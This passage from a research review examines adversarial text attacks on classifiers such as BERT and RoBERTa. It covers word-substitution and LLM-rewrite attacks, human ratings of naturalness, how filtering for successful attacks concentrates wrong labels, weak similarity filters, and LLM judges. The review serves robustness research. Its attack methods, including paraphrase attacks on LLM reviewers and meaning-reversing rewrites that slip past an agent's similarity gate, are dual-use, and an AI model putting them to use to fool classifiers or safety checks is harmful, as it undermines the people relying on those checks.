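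The examples in PromptAttack's prompts only illustrate a kind of edit. To imitate attackers, a developer would instead give the LLM real messages that had got past the filter and ask for new ones written in the same way, including the misspellings and padding.

An LLM may clean up the language of the attacks it imitates, as LLMs did with crude and hateful language in tests by Przybyła and colleagues and by Sultana and colleagues. The developer would then get fluent text that no real attacker would send.

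It would also be harder to tell why the classifier had improved. Sinha and colleagues kept their generator no more capable than their classifier, but an LLM is far more capable than BERT, and training on any competent examples it writes could improve BERT's performance on the task. A fair test would need a second classifier, trained on the same number of examples written by the same LLM with no real attacks in its prompt. People would then have to try to fool both classifiers.

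## How valid and natural the examples look to human readers

Researchers who publish an attack usually ask only a few people to check its output. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed the human evaluations of 15 attacks and found that three had none and eight had between two and six participants. Word substitution does worse in larger independent studies. These studies also show that an attack can produce unnatural text even when it preserves the label, and can reverse the label even when the text looks natural. Reversed labels are the more dangerous of these faults for training.

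### How much of TextFooler's success depends on changed meaning

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older genetic attack, which combines word swaps over many rounds. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each attack on each dataset, the study collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples.

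Morris and colleagues wanted an average human rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

When workers sorted real Rotten Tomatoes sentences from altered ones, they called 57% of TextFooler's sentences altered, against 18.6% of the untouched ones.

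The table compares attacks on BERT classifiers by ordinary TextFooler and by Morris and colleagues' stricter version, which adds a grammar checker. Workers rated meaning for only the three review datasets.

| Dataset | Meaning, original limits | Meaning, strict limits | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
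| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, and the grammar checker accounted for little of the drop. On Rotten Tomatoes, removing the grammar checker raised the strict version's success rate only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 28.7%, and removing the limit on individual words raised it to 52.9%. Grammatical swaps that fool the classifier are therefore easy to find, but much harder to find if they must also keep the meaning.

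Fewer of TextFooler's examples would be useless for training than the fall suggests. A word swap can damage a review's meaning without changing its correct label, as when TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens" in a film review. The readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave the expected label to 85.9% of TextFooler's altered reviews. Most of the examples that the strict limits ruled out were therefore probably odd or inexact but still correctly labelled.

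### Retraining on the stricter examples

Morris and colleagues also used both kinds of example as training data. They ran each version of the attack on the 9,595 training sentences of Rotten Tomatoes. Ordinary TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and the strict version produced 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the training data and trained BERT on each copy for ten epochs, five times, each from a different random starting point.

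Retraining on either set of examples did not significantly change the classifiers' robustness when they were attacked with both versions. Accuracy on unchanged test sentences fell slightly after retraining on the ordinary examples and rose slightly after retraining on the stricter ones.

The robustness result contradicts the finding of Jin and colleagues, whose BERT classifier became somewhat harder to fool on the same dataset after training on TextFooler's examples. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied a lot between random starting points and even from one epoch to the next. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one classifier on each training set and happened to see an improvement.

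Accuracy was higher with the strict examples, but there were also far fewer of them. The 7,382 ordinary examples made the training set 77% larger, while the 825 strict ones made it only 9% larger and so could affect the classifier far less, for better or worse. Training on 825 ordinary examples would have separated the effect of quality from that of quantity. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that better-made examples do less damage to accuracy, and no evidence that they make a classifier more robust.

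### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues covered more attacks, running nine on DistilBERT classifiers with short reviews from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. Of their 378 participants, 178 came through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the rest through a crowdsourcing site.

Overall, participants gave the expected label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. The results differed greatly between attacks. In the table, FGA and IGA are genetic attacks, and Kuleshov is a greedy search named after its first author. Clarity is the average rating, from 1 to 4, of how clear the meaning was.

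| Text | Readers gave the expected label | Readers suspected alteration | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 |
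| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 |

Readers found texts from BAE and CLARE less suspicious than those from most of the other attacks, but their labels for these texts matched the original ones only slightly more often than chance. Both attacks choose replacement words with a masked language model, which is consistent with Yoo and Qi's suspicion that BERT's substitutions had changed the correct label of some of their training examples. Readers found TextFooler's texts more suspicious than BAE's, but the original label still fit far more of them. A developer who chose between the two on naturalness alone would pick BAE, and readers would reject the labels on nearly half of the resulting training examples.

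The 60.3% figure is probably higher than it would be for the attacks' ordinary output, because Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%. This overrepresented heavily edited texts, and participants grew more suspicious as more words changed. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, which gives them an advantage in the comparison. The share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the expected label, presumably because one badly chosen word is enough to reverse the meaning of a short review.

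### What makes readers suspicious

Participants were more likely to suspect an altered text when they found its meaning less clear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", 75.7% of those they rated "barely clear", 56.7% of the "almost clear" ones and 25.5% of the "very clear" ones. Readers who can't work out what a reviewer meant look for an explanation, and a machine's interference is an obvious one when they have just read about it in the questionnaire.

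Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants suspected only 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammar errors, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none. The researchers conclude that grammar doesn't explain suspicion, and suggest that people's idea of a mistake differs from a grammar checker's. People also make mistakes when they write reviews, so an error isn't necessarily a sign that a machine changed the text.

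A simpler explanation is that the analysis reversed the answers. The question printed in the paper's questionnaire is "Does the text respect grammar rules?", but the analysis counts "yes" as a report of errors. If participants answered the printed question, they suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical, as one would expect.

Two other oddities would also disappear. On the published reading, people found the fewest errors in BERT-Attack's texts when they saw them alone, but the most added errors when they compared them with the originals. CLARE's texts showed the opposite pattern. People also reported fewer errors as more words changed, on that reading, while a grammar checker found more. Unless the live form used different wording, bad grammar probably did make readers suspicious.

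Suspicion also depends on how researchers measure it. Tonni and colleagues collected 3,715 ratings of Rotten Tomatoes sentences on a five-point scale, from "very confident" that a person had written the text unaided to "very confident" that a computer had altered it. Raters leaned towards the computer-altered end for only 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals. The figure for TextFooler was 21%, compared with 57% in Morris and colleagues' study of the same attack on the same dataset.

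The "uncertain" option in the middle of the scale doesn't explain the difference. Even if every uncertain answer counted as suspicion, raters would have suspected 31% of TextFooler's sentences and 24% of the originals. The two teams' attack settings and workers may have differed.

Tonni and colleagues also found BAE's examples more suspicious than TextFooler's, the reverse of Dyrmishi and colleagues' result, and they don't know why. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score to only 43. With this much disagreement, a modest difference in naturalness between two attacks means little if it comes from two or three raters.

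Tonni and colleagues trained a program on their ratings to predict how suspicious a sentence would look, and made TextFooler reject candidates that scored badly. They then showed people 23 pairs of sentences, chosen because ordinary TextFooler had produced especially suspicious text. In 18 of the pairs, a majority of raters thought the filtered version was more likely to have been written by a human. The filter improved some of TextFooler's worst output, but TextFooler could still make only single-word swaps.

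### People do no better with the same word swaps

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would choose word substitutions better than algorithms do. They asked 43 people to change individual words in IMDB reviews until a RoBERTa classifier gave the wrong answer. Participants saw which words most affected the classifier's prediction and how its confidence changed after each try, but they couldn't add, remove or rearrange words.

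Participants fooled the classifier on 86% of the reviews when they could use any replacement, but on 49% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowd workers.

Four algorithms attacked the same 170 reviews, and other people then rated each version's sentiment and naturalness from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table cover only the successful examples that kept their sentiment.

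| Who chose the words | Fooled the classifier | Of these, kept the sentiment | Average loss of naturalness | Average calls to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 (a gain) | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People needed far fewer tries than the algorithms, but their examples kept the sentiment least often and weren't significantly more or less natural than any algorithm's. The naturalness comparison includes fewer than 50 of the participants' examples, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it does make a large human advantage unlikely.

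Many more of BAE's examples kept their original labels here than in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, probably because the reviews were longer. When TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score because the rest of it was plainly hostile. A word swap is therefore less likely to change the label of a long review than that of a single sentence.

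The participants' difficulty suggests that the main obstacle is word swapping itself. A replacement has to fit the same slot in the sentence, mean nearly the same thing and still mislead the classifier, and English often has no such word. An experiment by Morris and colleagues supports this. Under their strict limits, a genetic search called the classifier about 160 times as often as TextFooler's greedy search, but raised the success rate on Rotten Tomatoes only from 10.6% to 12.0%. If many good swaps existed, the extra searching should have found more of them.

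Mozes and colleagues suggest that researchers turn to changing whole phrases. This is a good argument for letting an attack make larger edits, which LLMs do easily, but it doesn't show that readers will find the results natural.

### How far the advantage of LLM text is established

Evaluators in Wang and colleagues' study found LLM-Attack's examples less suspicious than those made by word substitution, but the linguists in Przybyła and colleagues' study had no consistent preference on naturalness. The many newer studies are of limited help because they tend to measure something slightly different.

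*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes an attack that rewords the abstracts of scientific papers to change the scores that an LLM reviewer gives them. Human raters found no significant difference in naturalness between the attack's output, plain paraphrases and the output of the other methods tested. The attack also preserved meaning about as well as plain paraphrasing. This suggests that an LLM can write text intended to cause a wrong answer without the writing becoming noticeably worse. One of the other methods, built to make chatbots break their rules, scored moderately well on naturalness but failed to preserve the meaning, the same combination that BAE shows with single words.

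*Q-FAKER* is an attack that keeps the first half of a text and has GPT-2, a language model that predates instruction-following LLMs, write the rest. Four people rated the naturalness of the texts on a scale of 1 to 5. The generated texts scored 4.11 on one dataset and 3.87 on another, while the original texts scored 3.93 and 3.64.

Raters judged how much each text seemed like unmanipulated human writing, and they scored the altered texts higher than the human-written originals. *Q-FAKER* attributes this to the originals being informal and often ungrammatical online messages. The raters seem to have given higher scores to tidier writing.

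Pfründer and colleagues had people check whether Llama's rewritten stories kept their meaning, but didn't ask whether the stories sounded natural. Their style measurements give some indication of naturalness. The Flesch-Kincaid grade uses the length of words and sentences to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Llama's rewrites raised the grade by seven to nine years on average, while people's rewrites of similar stories raised it by two to four.

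One original story described a breakfast with a niece and ended with a remark about the weather. Llama's version ended by calling it a perfect day to "create lasting memories". A human participant's version had stray capitals and a run-on sentence. Llama's is more fluent, but it reads more like an advertisement than a story an aunt or uncle would tell.

These studies support the claim that LLM rewrites are usually grammatical and easy to read, so they avoid the most obvious fault of word substitution. It is less certain whether readers think the usual writers of such texts produced them, and this probably depends on how formally those people write.

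### Software as a judge of naturalness

Many papers use automatic scores instead of human readers, and some of these scores favour text written by a language model. Perplexity is the clearest case, because language models tend to write predictable text. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) found that human writing typically has higher perplexity than AI text, so a score that treats low perplexity as a sign of naturalness can rank AI text above human writing.

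Perplexity can differ greatly between methods. On a set of Amazon reviews, it was 26 for *Q-FAKER*'s examples, 194 for PWWS's and 1,281 for BERT-Attack's. BERT-Attack's word swaps do look odd to people, but a perplexity 49 times higher than *Q-FAKER*'s doesn't mean that its texts are 49 times less natural.

Scores that compare an altered text with its original have a different weakness, which is that they correlate only weakly with how suspicious the text looks to readers. Tonni and colleagues checked eleven such scores against their suspicion ratings, and none had a correlation stronger than −0.14, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. A word swap can leave a sentence almost identical by these measures and still introduce a word that makes readers suspect the text was altered.

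LLMs are more promising judges because they can answer the same questions as people. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave several LLMs and three English teachers the same instructions and texts. Some texts were stories by people or GPT-2, and others came from word-substitution attacks. The better LLMs agreed with the teachers about which groups of texts were better.

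Agreement on individual texts was much weaker. The teachers' grammar ratings of single stories had a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.14 with those of one of the stronger LLMs. Such an LLM judge can help compare two attacks over hundreds of examples, but it is poorly suited to deciding which individual examples belong in a training set.

Chiang and Lee also noticed that ChatGPT tended to give violent or impolite stories low marks for likability, which they thought was probably due to its safety training. If a model judge has the same bias when rating naturalness, it will rate softened versions of abusive messages above realistic ones, which is the wrong ranking for training a hate-speech filter.

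Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate suspicion on their five-point scale, and found that it was better at detecting altered text than at predicting which texts people would suspect. It also made plain mistakes. It gave a 4 to a genuine review in which the reviewer joked about "yawning with admiration", on the grounds that people don't usually yawn at what they admire. It gave the lowest score, 1, to a sentence in which TextFooler had changed "evocative" to "plaintive" and "hypnotic" to "melodious".

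Researchers still use language models as judges. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to assess the fluency of adversarial examples, and the older attacks in its comparison scored between about 13% and 50%. A higher score for a new attack shows that GPT-4o rates its text as more fluent, but human readers may not agree.

None of these tests settles whether LLM judges favour text written by LLMs. Chiang and Lee's better judges preferred human stories to machine-written ones, which is mildly reassuring, but the machine-written stories came from GPT-2, whose prose was weak. Favouritism is harder to rule out when a current LLM judges another's more polished text. Until someone checks such judgements against those of human readers, a high score from an LLM judge is weaker evidence for an LLM rewrite than for a word swap.

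LLM judges have a better record on meaning, with exceptions. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged whether each of 500 paraphrased questions still asked the same thing, and their majority verdicts broadly matched those of LLM judges. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that LLM judges often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they read like riddles. It responded with a better prompt, a rule that only the top score counted as a pass, and a separate filter for paraphrases that strayed too far from the original.

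## Keeping the label correct when text is rewritten freely

An LLM told to make a classifier fail can do so by changing the meaning of the text, as some of the PromptAttack and Deceptor rewrites seem to have done. The original label may then be wrong, but the attack is still counted as a success. Word substitution can also make the label wrong, as readers' labels for BAE and CLARE showed, but free rewriting gives an LLM many more ways to change the meaning.

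### Why apparent failures collect wrong labels

Suppose that an LLM rewrites 1,000 texts, all of which the classifier labels correctly. Only 50 of the rewrites need a new label, and the classifier follows the new meaning in 45 of those. It makes mistakes on 95 of the other 950. (These numbers are invented.)

| Rewrites | Classifier keeps its answer | Classifier changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label is the same (950) | 855 | 95 |
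| Correct label has changed (50) | 5 | 45 |

An attack keeps only the 140 rewrites in the right-hand column. Of these, 45 have the wrong label, which is 32%, although the LLM changed the label of only 5% of the texts. A classifier that works reasonably well changes its answer far more often when the meaning has changed than when it hasn't, so selecting the apparent failures also selects the bad labels. In general,

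$$\text{share of wrong labels} = \frac{pf}{pf+(1-p)e}$$

where $p$ is the share of rewrites whose correct label changed, $f$ is how often the classifier follows such a change, and $e$ is its error rate on valid rewrites. Here $p$ is 0.05, $f$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.1.

The problem gets worse as the classifier improves. If training cuts $e$ from 10% to 2%, the next 1,000 rewrites will contain only 19 real failures and the same 45 false ones, so 70% of the selected labels will be wrong. This is a particular danger when a developer regenerates the examples during training.

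Checking a random sample of all 1,000 rewrites would suggest an error rate of 5%, but people have to check a sample of the 140 to find the true rate in the training set. The developer could instead train on all 1,000 as plain augmentation. This keeps the share of wrong labels at 5%, but fewer than one text in ten would correct a mistake.

### Limits on wording and similarity

Most attacks try to filter out bad rewrites automatically. The filter in PromptAttack, by Xu and colleagues, combines two common tests. It keeps a rewrite if the share of changed words is no higher than one limit and the BERTScore is no lower than another. Otherwise it restores the original text, and the attack on that text fails.

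BERTScore compares two sentences word by word. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the word's context. BERTScore then matches each word in one sentence with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. It repeats this in the opposite direction and combines the two averages into a score, which is 1 for identical sentences.

Xu and colleagues let the LLM change up to 15% of the words when it edited characters or words, and set no limit when it rewrote a whole sentence. They set the minimum BERTScore to the average score of the examples in AdvGLUE, the older adversarial collection, which was between 0.924 and 0.938 depending on the task.

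The filter removes many apparently successful attacks. With worked examples in the prompt, PromptAttack fooled GPT-3.5 on 59.2% of texts without the filter and 48.3% with it. On film reviews, the filter reduced the attack's success rate against the smaller Llama 2 model from 99.9% to 48.4%. Xu and colleagues consider the unfiltered rates meaningless, because an adversarial example has to keep the original text's meaning.

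However, neither test checks whether the label is still correct. The invented review "A dull plot, but the two leads make it worth watching" has eleven words, so a 15% limit allows one change. Replacing "watching" with "skipping" stays within the limit but reverses the verdict. The rewrite "The story drags, but I'd still see it for the two lead actors" keeps the verdict but exceeds the limit because it changes most of the words. A word limit is therefore of little use for free rewriting.

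A minimum BERTScore of 0.93 is also less strict than it sounds, because even very poor matches get high scores. One older attack turned "Rock band Phish holds final concert in Vermont" into "Rock band Pish clasp fial crnceot in green", which still scored 0.80.

A more direct test is to score texts whose labels were reversed on purpose. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, had GPT-4o-mini reverse the sentiment of film reviews by changing a few words. The results kept about 87% of the original wording and had an average BERTScore of 0.969, well above PromptAttack's minimum of 0.933 for film reviews. When the prompt asked for "a negative sentence" without telling the LLM to preserve the text, the average was 0.895. So the filter would probably pass most reversals that change only a few words, but catch many of those made without trying to preserve the text. The comparison is approximate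 because the two teams may have calculated BERTScore with different language models.

### Why a negated sentence looks similar

Many other filters compare whole sentences by the cosine similarity of their vectors, and have the same weakness. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" means almost the same, but replaces two words and adds another. Inserting "not" after "may" keeps all seven original words and reverses the claim. A measure that responds strongly to wording will rate the negated sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase is, even though a fact-checking classifier should give the negated sentence the opposite label.

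Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a similarity check from a working AI agent system that was meant to detect when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. It missed all 56 such changes. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and the two instructions had a similarity of 0.96.

The check's cutoff was only 0.60, but even the best cutoff for the test data would have done little better than guessing. The broken instructions scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The check did worse on changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", than on negation.

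These test sets were small, one person labelled them, and they contained instructions rather than reviews or news. In the best two of nine set-ups, the vectors could still often distinguish reversals from paraphrases when both shared the same amount of wording with the original. In ordinary writing, though, reversals tend to share much more of the original's wording than paraphrases do.

A similarity filter can therefore make the selection effect worse. If it passed 40 of the 45 false failures in the example above but only 50 of the 95 real ones, the share of wrong labels would rise from 32% to 44%.

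Developers still use fixed cutoffs. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a method for detecting AI-generated text, accepts paraphrases with a similarity of at least 0.85. In its preliminary tests, lower cutoffs let in rewrites with a different meaning, and higher ones removed useful variety. For this task, even a perfect test of meaning couldn't guarantee a correct label, because a language model's paraphrase of a person's text is machine-written even if the meaning stays the same.

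A developer can also set a filter to accept only the rewrites most likely to keep the original meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested a model that estimates how likely two sentences are to mean the same. At a strict setting, about 92% of the pairs it accepted were true paraphrases, but it found only 6.5% of all the true paraphrases. The 92% is uncertain because the reported errors imply that the model accepted only about 24 pairs. *Guarding the Meaning* argues that rejecting good paraphrases does less harm than accepting bad ones, since it only makes the training set smaller. That is reasonable if rewrites are easy to produce, but the accepted rewrites may all be very close to their originals.

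### Testing for entailment

*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) uses an inference model to check LLM rewrites of hypotheses, and accepts a rewrite only if it and the original entail each other. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, as the earlier example of changing "kid" to "girl" shows.

Two-way entailment is too strict a test for some tasks. The two versions of the invented film review are both positive, but they don't strictly entail each other, because a film can be worth watching without this reviewer wanting to see it. The test suits sentiment less well than inference and fact-checking, where a small logical difference can change the label.

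It also depends on an inference model, which can make mistakes. Frias tried an inference model in place of the similarity check. It ranked a faithful rewrite above a broken one 83% of the time on the first test set, but only 53% of the time on a separately written set. Guessing would give 50%.

### LLM judges and human checks

An LLM judge can consider the task as well as the wording, but it accepts a fair number of bad rewrites. *SECA* (2025) used an LLM to check whether reworded questions kept their meaning, and compared its decisions with those of two people. One person rejected 23% of the rewrites that the LLM had accepted, and the other rejected 32%. The LLM never rejected a rewrite that either person accepted, so its only errors were accepting bad rewrites. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 52 questions, 31 of which the LLM accepted.

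*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a better result on 150 examples. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 and 0.64 between the judge and each of the two people, and 0.63 between the two people, so on this task the judge agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other.

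An LLM judge that agrees with people on ordinary texts may not agree with them on attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that LLMs used to judge whether chatbot answers are harmful did little better than chance on attack results, although they usually agree well with people on fixed test sets. They also overstated how often the attacks succeeded.

Several judges may do better than one. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, used three to build training data for an inference classifier:

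1. An LLM receives a premise, a label and a few similar examples, and writes a hypothesis that should fit the label.
2. The program keeps the hypothesis only if the target classifier gets it wrong.
3. Three other LLMs label it independently, and it goes into the training set only if all three choose the intended label.
4. The classifier trains on the original and new examples together, and the process starts again.

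The third step directly addresses the selection effect, because a hypothesis that doesn't fit its label has to get past three judges. The researchers also trained classifiers without this step. The table shows accuracy with their best way of choosing prompt examples and their best mix of old and new training data.

| Test set | Before | New examples, no judges | New examples, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
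| SNLI | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| ANLI | 75.0% | 78.9% | 81.0% |
| MNLI | 54.7% | 70.0% | 72.0% |

The judges added one or two points, while the unchecked examples had already added between 3 and 15. The judges added less than one point with the other two ways of choosing prompt examples. Either the LLM made few labelling mistakes or the classifier tolerated them. The study had no human labels, so we can't tell which. Sinha and colleagues had also found that data with more correct labels wasn't reliably more useful.

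In VAULT, a small RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI scored 75% on ANLI before it was trained on any adversarial examples. Sinha and colleagues' larger BERT classifier scored far lower, even after training on human attacks from ANLI. The two teams may not have used the same test examples or scoring, so the ANLI figures should be treated with some caution.

Human checks remain the standard for the other filters, but human judges also make mistakes and disagree. The two linguists who judged LLM rewrites for Przybyła and colleagues agreed only 75% of the time on which version of a text kept its meaning better. Asking people to label only the rewrite avoids this comparison.

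### Changing the label on purpose

A rewrite that changes the correct label is harmful only if the text keeps its old label. In counterfactual rewriting, the developer asks for a small edit that changes the label, then gives the text its new label. Kaushik and colleagues paid people to do this with film reviews, and LLMs can now do it far more cheaply. An attack would discard the five texts in the bottom left of the first table, but they are ideal counterfactuals because their meaning changed while the classifier's prediction stayed the same.

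Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, stress that some researchers use "counterfactual" for an edit that changes the classifier's prediction, whether or not the correct label changes. Such an edit helps explain the classifier's behaviour, but the prediction alone is not enough to relabel the text. If the correct label hasn't changed, the text is an adversarial example and should keep its old label.

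The same study measured how often LLMs succeed in changing the correct label. Five LLMs with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote counterfactuals using two methods. Ninety native English speakers then labeled 45 of these counterfactuals for each combination of LLM, method and dataset. The ranges in the table cover all ten combinations of LLM and method.

| Task | People gave a new label | People kept the old label |
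|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) | 42–73% | 27–58% |
| News topics (AG News) | 62–87% | 13–38% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 100% | 0% |

A developer who assumed every edit had worked would mislabel at least a quarter of the film sentences, and more than half with the worst combination. Label errors on news could be more common than the table suggests, because there are four topics and an edit may produce a topic other than the intended one.

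The inference result is hard to believe because it means that people gave a new label to all 450 examples, even though annotators in the study agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords strongly influenced the participants.

Many failures were incomplete edits. To turn a baseball report into business news, one LLM added "stock market" and had the pitcher Randy Johnson strike out "14 deals". It left the teams and the score unchanged, so the text doesn't clearly belong to either topic. *iFlip* (2026) found a similar fault in earlier methods, which often changed only some mentions of a person or thing.

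LLM judges were a poor substitute for the participants. Even the best judge's count of changed labels differed from theirs by 22.78 points on average. On film sentences, the judges usually saw too many changes. In the most extreme case, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters counted 86% of its own rewrites as successful, while people counted 42%. On news and inference, judges usually saw too few. (The paper's definition of these gaps gives them the opposite sign, but that would put some judges above 100%.)

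Judges from a different model family, without extra training on the dataset, most often gave the labels closest to people's. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on each dataset labelled ordinary texts very accurately but tended to be worse judges of the rewrites. Training on counterfactuals labelled by judges that agreed better with people also tended to produce better classifiers.

### SALAD: training on both kinds of rewrite

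SALAD, introduced by Bae and colleagues, trains a classifier to ignore changes that don't affect the correct label and respond to those that do, by pairing each text with two others.

The "positive" partner has the same label. To make it, the program first tests which parts of speech matter, for instance by deleting all the verbs and measuring how much accuracy an ordinary classifier loses. For film reviews, verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs mattered. The program then replaces a few of the other words, such as "the" or "for", with a marker for an unknown word, choosing different ones in each epoch. This keeps the sentence structure and is unlikely to change the label, but it doesn't produce natural text.

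The "negative" partner is a counterfactual. GPT-4o-mini receives the text, its label and the words that matter, and is told to change a few of those words so that the opposite label applies. For example, one reviewer had never been "so glad to see ending credits roll", which the LLM changed to say that the reviewer had always been "so happy to see the beginning credits roll".

Training then combines two losses:

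$$L = (1-\lambda)L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{triplet}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss for predicting labels. $L_{\text{triplet}}$ compares the classifier's internal vectors for the original and its two partners. It reaches zero once the positive partner is closer to the original than the negative partner is by a set margin, on average over the batch. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.9 for film reviews and inference.

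The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa classifiers, averaged over three training runs. EDA is the random word-editing method described earlier. The edited tests consist of texts that people changed so that a different label would be correct.

| Test | Ordinary training | EDA | Human counterfactuals | SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, unchanged | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| Film reviews, edited | 92.3% | 93.7% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
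| Four other sentiment datasets | 85.6% | 90.4% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| Sexist statements, edited | 49.2% | 37.7% | 91.8% | 88.5% |
| Inference, edited | 69.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% | 80.9% |
| Inference, hard MNLI examples | 73.6% | 71.0% | 71.6% | 74.5% |

SALAD's clearest gains are on edited sexist statements and edited inference examples, where random edits made the classifier worse. On the other sentiment datasets, EDA achieved almost three quarters of SALAD's improvement without an LLM.

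When Bae and colleagues trained an inference classifier on the counterfactuals without the positive partners or the triplet loss, its accuracy on the hard MNLI examples was 68.8%, below the 73.6% from ordinary training. One possible reason is that the LLM wrote only entailments and contradictions, so the extra data had no neutral examples.

The edited tests are fixed sets that measure whether a classifier detects a real change in meaning. Nobody tested these classifiers against an attacker who searches for edits that fool them without changing the meaning, so a SALAD classifier might still fail against one. Bae and colleagues also didn't check whether GPT-4o-mini's edits had changed the labels. The 95.9% score on edited film reviews suggests that most of the sentiment labels were right, or that the wrong ones had little effect on the classifier.

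## Diversity, accuracy and cost

Even with correct labels, extra training texts may add little if they resemble one another. LLM rewrites are often more varied than rule-based rewrites or word substitutions, as supporters expect from their broader changes. But the variety doesn't reliably make classifiers more accurate, though supporters expect it to, and LLM rewrites cost more.

In most of the studies, researchers used plain augmentation and measured the classifiers' performance on ordinary test texts. They didn't attack the classifiers, so their results don't show whether robustness improved.

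### What raises a diversity score

Some scores compare a rewrite with its own seed text. Jaccard dissimilarity is the share of words that appear in only one of the two:

$$J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct words in each text. The invented review "A dull plot, but the two leads make it worth watching" and its LLM rewrite, "The story drags, but I'd still see it for the two lead actors", use 19 distinct words between them and share four, so the score is 0.79. The version of the review with the typo "maek" scores 0.17. A weather forecast that shared no words with the review would score 1, the maximum.

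Other scores describe a whole set of texts. Vocabulary size is the number of different words in the set, and the type-token ratio is that number divided by the total number of words. Typos raise both, because each new misspelling counts as a new word. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve augmentation methods in *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, and random keyboard errors produced the largest vocabulary.

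Typos do less to raise embedding scores, which measure how far apart the texts' vectors are or how evenly they are spread. But a text that has drifted off the subject also has a vector far from the others, so lost meaning can raise these scores too.

In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) translated online comments into ten other languages and back, using several translation programs. GPT-4-turbo's versions scored highest on every diversity measure, with a Jaccard dissimilarity of 0.96. But their average cosine similarity to the original comments was only 0.15, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4's versions, so most of them seemed barely related to the originals.

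### Why an LLM repeats itself

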